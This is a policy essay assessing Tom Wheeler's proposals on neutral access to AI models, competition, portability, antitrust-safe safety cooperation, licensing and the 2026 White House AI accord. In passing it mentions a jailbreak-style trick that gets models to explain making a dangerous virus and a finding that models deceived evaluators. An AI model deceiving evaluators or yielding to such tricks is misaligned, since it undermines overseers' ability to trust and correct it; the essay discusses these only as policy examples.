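*AI Neutrality* gives two other examples. In January 2026, according to press reports, Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, an independent coding tool that was Anthropic's customer and had xAI as its own customer. The second example, about compute, provides evidence that Wheeler's January essay lacked. An FTC investigation found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for advanced chips so that it could serve its partner, a big model developer.

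### Are models essential if developers can switch?

Ramzanali and Wheeler call models essential infrastructure, but the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp gives good reasons to doubt this. In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (2026), he argues that market shares are a poor guide to power in digital markets because customers can switch easily or use several suppliers at once. He cites the growth of Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable.

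Menlo's figures in *AI Neutrality* fit his view fairly well, since they show a concentrated market whose leader changed within two years. OpenAI received half of business spending on model APIs at the end of 2023, but by 2025 its share had fallen to 27%, behind Anthropic's 40% and ahead of Google's 21%. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.)

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that this could be a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another takes the lead and exploits it for a few months. That is possible, but such a monopolist should be able to raise prices while its lead lasts, and model prices have been falling. Windsurf is better evidence of dependence, because it lost users when it lost access to Claude, even though it had other models to offer. This suggests that a model can be essential to a particular product for a while even if no single model is essential to the whole AI economy.

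The comparison with telecommunications is also weakest here. Wheeler, quoted in Mireles's *Regulating AI* (2026), says the lesson of the telephone industry applies "not because AI is telecom" but because technological transitions create chokepoints. The chokepoints differ, though, because a website can reach a broadband company's subscribers at home only through that company's network, while an application developer can reach the same users with a different model. A telephone company also carries a message without changing it, whereas a model generates the answer, so "equal service" is harder to define and the provider has more reason to care who the customer is.

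### Who decides what is unjust?

A model provider might sell its own coding agent for $20 a month, while a heavy user of a rival agent needs $60 worth of model access at the provider's published API price. The rival would lose money on that user if it matched the $20 price, even though the provider charges every outside customer the same. A regulator would have to decide whether the provider is discriminating, offering a temporary discount or passing on a real saving from running both services together. That would require knowing what the model costs to run and how much of that cost to attribute to the coding agent.

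Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of regulator open. Congress could give the job to the FTC, the FCC or a new digital agency, and could also let states and private companies sue. The FTC might try to write the rule under its existing powers, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect that to be challenged in court. Brookings' *Google's antitrust troubles demonstrate the need for a digital regulator* (2024) argues that neither the courts nor the FTC can supervise a technology company's conduct continuously, and that Congress should create an agency to do it.

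The Google case partly supports this. More than a year after Mehta's ruling, Google and the enforcers are still arguing over what it requires, and Google says the government wants measures beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. An agency could settle such disputes with more expertise than a judge, though companies could still appeal its decisions in court.

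### Refusing a dangerous customer

A supplier of powerful AI models sometimes has good reasons to turn a customer away, so *AI Neutrality* calls for exceptions covering unlawful activity, AI efforts by adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. The draft statute clearly lets a provider refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries and those on government sanctions or security lists.

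The exception for other dangerous customers has a drafting mistake. It states that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that nothing in the law *prevents* a provider from doing so. Under the current wording, a provider that refused to serve a suspected criminal who was on no official list would have to argue that the refusal was reasonable under the general rule. It would probably win, but Congress should fix the wording.

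Harder cases involve lawful customers with weak safeguards, such as a startup that lets anonymous users ask a model about dangerous biology. A provider might cut off the startup for safety, or use safety as an excuse to get rid of a competitor. It would help if the provider published its grounds for refusal in advance, because a regulator could then check whether it applied the same standard to its own applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler's essay has no explicit safety exception, though its ban covers only "unjust" discrimination.

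### Would companies invest less?

A company that must serve its rivals may expect a smaller return from building a better model, since it can't reserve the model for its own applications. But neither proposal caps prices, so providers could still charge enough to recover their costs, and Ramzanali and Rajan would let them charge different prices for different tiers of service. The proposals would therefore probably discourage investment less than utility-style price regulation would, although nobody has tested such rules on AI models.

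Two side effects seem more worrying. First, Ramzanali and Rajan aim their rule at providers that offer an API to outsiders, so a company could escape it by keeping its best model for its own products. That would leave independent developers worse off. Second, published prices and equal terms make it harder to offer one customer a private discount, which may be an important form of competition in a market where three companies receive 88% of the spending. Public price lists would also show each company what the others charge.

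### Making it easier to leave

Regulators have less need to police how a supplier treats its customers if those customers can leave easily. In his January 2026 Brookings essay, Wheeler called for interoperability and data portability as well as nondiscriminatory access, but he didn't explain how they would work in AI.

The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving data between services, says in *future of AI portability* (2025) that people who use a chatbot directly need data portability, while companies that build applications on a model need interoperability so that they can change models easily. Much of the technical work for interoperability is already done, as marketplaces like OpenRouter show. The remaining work comes from differences between models. A developer who has spent months adjusting instructions to suit Claude will have to test and rewrite many of them for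 Gemini, even with a common API.

Portability could do more for ordinary users, because an assistant becomes more useful as it learns about them. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes that applications make this memory of the user portable through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Users could keep past conversations and summaries in a "hub" of their choice, which each application would read from and write to. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is giving companies a reason to take part. A hub holding years of private conversations would also be an attractive target for attackers, so the paper calls for protections built into the standard, as in open banking.

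### Europe's rules stop short of generative AI

The European Union already has rules of the kind Wheeler wants. Its Digital Markets Act bars designated "gatekeeper" companies from favoring their own products, tying products together or discriminating in access to their platforms. Ramzanali and Wheeler think these bans fit the problems they see in AI, but they report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI services. The act could still affect AI features in services it already covers, such as Google Search, but it would not have helped Windsurf.

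American critics would not want to copy the act in any case. ITIF's *Antitrust Undone* (2026) attributes the disagreement to different views of the purpose of competition law. European law has tended to protect decentralized markets and "fair" competition, while American law since the late 1970s has focused on efficiency and consumer welfare. Wheeler's rules are closer to the European tradition, so American courts and agencies used to asking whether consumers pay more would need clear instructions from Congress to apply them. Those instructions could also become outdated quickly, since a law written around API access in 2026 might not cover what developers depend on a few years later.

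## How rivals could cooperate on safety without colluding

Wheeler's access rules would make AI companies compete harder, but he also wants them to work together on safety. He and Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, discussed both goals in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (July 2024). The FTC and the Justice Department were then investigating deals between AI companies and others. Wheeler and Levin supported the investigations but worried that fear of antitrust law would stop rivals from agreeing on safety standards. The opposite danger is that companies would use safety meetings as cover for a cartel, an agreement among competitors to raise prices or limit what they produce.

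Suppose two AI companies find that the same trick gets both their models to explain how to make a dangerous virus. If they share the trick and a fix for it, almost everyone gains. If they also agree to hold back their next models for six months, the public may be safer, but customers wait longer for a better product and neither company risks losing business to the other.

### Standards with a supervisor

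Wheeler and Levin want a supervised process for identifying safety problems and bringing companies and civil society together to write standards and revise them as the technology changes. Companies that exceeded the minimum would earn rewards in the market. Auditors would keep checking compliance, and violators would face penalties. This resembles the code-writing process Wheeler had proposed for his digital agency.

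They think voluntary codes fail because one careless company can do serious harm however careful the others are, and because nobody can punish a company for breaking its promise. Without uniform standards, they expect a "race to the bottom" in which companies profit by cutting corners and leave society to deal with the consequences.

The market rewards are the least developed part of the model. Wheeler and Levin borrowed them from a cybersecurity proposal, where they make sense because a bank that buys insecure software can lose its own money. But someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has little reason to pay more for one that a stranger can't use to design a weapon. The government could create a reward by buying only from companies that exceed the standard, but Wheeler and Levin don't discuss this.

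### How FINRA and NERC work

Their main models are two industry bodies that work under government supervision. One, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

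The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which grew out of the power industry's old voluntary body, writes standards to prevent blackouts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a new problem. Power companies that violate an approved standard face fines.

The AI industry already has part of such a system. Lawfare points out that every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management. Unlike FINRA, the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

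AI would be harder to supervise than the securities or power industry. A handful of companies lead AI, and they could write the rules to suit themselves more easily than a few of FINRA's thousands of member firms could. Power companies often serve separate territories and all suffer when the grid fails, so they have less to gain than AI companies do from holding one another back. An AI supervisor would also have to understand the technology as well as the companies do, but Third Way, a Washington think tank, reports that the federal center that tests AI models has too few staff and a budget of just $15 million.

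Wheeler and Levin also cite the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose enforceable code of ethics puts public safety first. The example is awkward because the society's code once banned competitive bidding, on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978.

### What antitrust law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by deciding whether an agreement does competition more harm than good. Wheeler and Levin want courts to judge safety cooperation this way. They cite *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, another Supreme Court case from 1978, in which the court worried about "overdeterrence", meaning that people threatened with criminal punishment for honest misjudgments may avoid useful conduct that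 is close to the legal limit.

*Gypsum* is only partly reassuring because it was a criminal case. The court held that prosecutors had to prove criminal intent against manufacturers who exchanged price information, but a company can still lose a civil suit without having meant any harm. The rule of reason also weighs effects on competition, not benefits to public safety in general. A lab could probably defend a shared safety test by arguing that it helps customers compare products. After the engineers' case, though, it would struggle to defend a joint slowdown by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

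Wheeler and Levin didn't want to wait for a court to settle the question, so they asked for a statement on AI similar to the one the FTC and the Justice Department jointly issued on cybersecurity in 2014. The agencies said then that sharing information about cyber threats was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", because such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans.

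Under that approach, AI companies could share methods of attack, ways to detect a misbehaving model and designs for safety tests. They could not share prices or business plans, which would presumably include launch dates and chip orders. Some information falls in between, such as the results of a safety test on an unreleased model, which can reveal how capable the model is and perhaps how soon it will come out. A government testing center could collect such results and tell other companies only about the danger.

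### The agencies went the other way

In December 2024, five months after the essay, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and offered no replacement. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC voted 3–2 and that the agencies thought the guidelines failed to account for AI and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak warned in her dissent that businesses would be "grasping in the dark". The International Center for Law & Economics quotes the dissent in its request for new safe harbors.

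In July 2026 the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The 2014 statement appears to still be in effect but covers only cyber threats. It would help companies share news of a hacking technique, but it would be less helpful for sharing a finding that their models were deceiving evaluators.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested the Justice Department's business review letters, in which the department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

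Guidance can't stop private lawsuits, a limit Wheeler and Levin only touch on when they note that the 2014 statement was not binding. In September 2026 a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged pact to slow development, a case described in Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit* (2026). Only Congress could give companies firm protection from such suits.

### Why Wheeler opposes licenses

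OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and make sure they met safety standards. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Wheeler called this "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted the standards and the agency, but not the licenses.

Wheeler drew on his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally received their licenses on the understanding that they would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got those obligations weakened or removed but kept the licenses, which shut out competitors. He expected AI licenses to enrich incumbents in the same way.

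He also thought licensing would be impractical, because anyone can download and modify an open model. "Pirate AI" would be about as easy to start as a pirate radio station. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to catch these stations, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

The comparison with radio is weaker than it looks, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so each radio license has to exclude somebody. An AI license could go to every developer that passes a test, much as a driver's license goes to anyone who passes a driving test. People who download an open model to avoid a license could also avoid Wheeler's standards.

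Wheeler's favorite example of a good standard is the Tickle Me Elmo doll. The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's limits on interference, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. The doll is a good example of regulating effects, but the FCC generally requires such devices to meet its rules before they go on sale, which is much like requiring a license that is open to anyone who qualifies.

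The case for checking models before release has become stronger since 2024, when Wheeler thought the policy debate was too concerned with a "hypothetical apocalypse". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, fearing cyberattacks, improvised regulation twice in summer 2026, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A published test would give companies more warning than emergency orders do.

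### The labs ask to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed to pace AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). From the other side of the antitrust debate, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

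Some of the proposals fit Wheeler and Levin's model much better than others. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff in July, that would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Such sharing is almost exactly the kind of cooperation the essay defends. A coordinated slowdown would not fit the model, because Wheeler and Levin wanted safety work that did not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity".

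The hardest proposal for their model came on November 30, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs could raise the limits as they showed they had adequate safeguards. Such a pact might prevent a disaster, but it would also give labs what members of a cartel would want, because every lab could save billions of dollars on training without falling behind.

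The safer legal route is for Congress or a regulator to set the limit, because companies would then be obeying the law instead of a private agreement. They can lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust law. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

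David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Michael Nelson had raised the same objection to Wheeler's digital agency. Sacks had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

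Sacks is right to be suspicious, but the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The waiting period would mostly slow the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. Expensive risk assessments could help the leaders stay ahead if small developers had to do them too.

### "Morally binding"

Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On September 29 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary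 "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

Earlier that month, Wheeler had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that someone has to make sure the labs' decisions serve the public interest. In October, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

He has a good point, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls can give a clean report even if the controls are weak. The accord has audits, but no common standard written with outsiders and no penalties. It also gives outsiders little more evidence for judging companies than earlier promises did. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023, but could judge them only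 by their public disclosures.

The accord may still be useful as a first step. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps", and the accord includes xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, has gone further by proposing an industry-backed body under federal oversight to set safety standards for the most advanced models. His proposal is close to what Wheeler and Levin described, except that the audits would be voluntary.

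### Would the standards favor incumbents?

Supervised standards could still protect the largest companies from competition. A $10 million audit would equal 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10% for a startup that brings in $100 million. The large companies would also have the most experts to send to standards meetings, and could propose tests that their models already pass.

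Congress could avoid much of the cost problem by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend huge sums on training. Wheeler's licensing essay instead called for obligations for "all providers of AI". There is a reason to include smaller providers, because small models can also do harm, but a startup that builds on someone else's model shouldn't have to repeat the provider's audit.

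Open-weight models are a harder problem. A standard might require developers to monitor how people use a model and cut off those who misuse it. Developers can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so the rule would in effect ban open-weight models. Because these models are also the main alternative to the three leaders, a reasonable safety rule could concentrate the market more than any of the contracts Wheeler criticizes.

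### Could more competition make AI less safe?

According to Lawfare's article, competition among labs has led to a race to the bottom on safety, and a series of employees worried about it have resigned. A lab that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Any lab can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord. But a lab is likely to lose more customers by delaying if it has more close rivals.

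This is a problem for Wheeler, who wants both more competitors and more caution. His best answer is enforceable standards that would make every lab pay for testing, so that none could gain by skipping it. That works only if the standards take effect before competition increases and also bind foreign labs that sell to the same customers.

Wheeler's access rules would put less pressure on labs to cut corners on safety than it might seem, because they would mainly help companies that build applications. A startup that sells a coding agent based on Claude puts little pressure on Anthropic to skip safety tests. Making compute cheaper and easier to get for new frontier labs would add to that pressure more directly.
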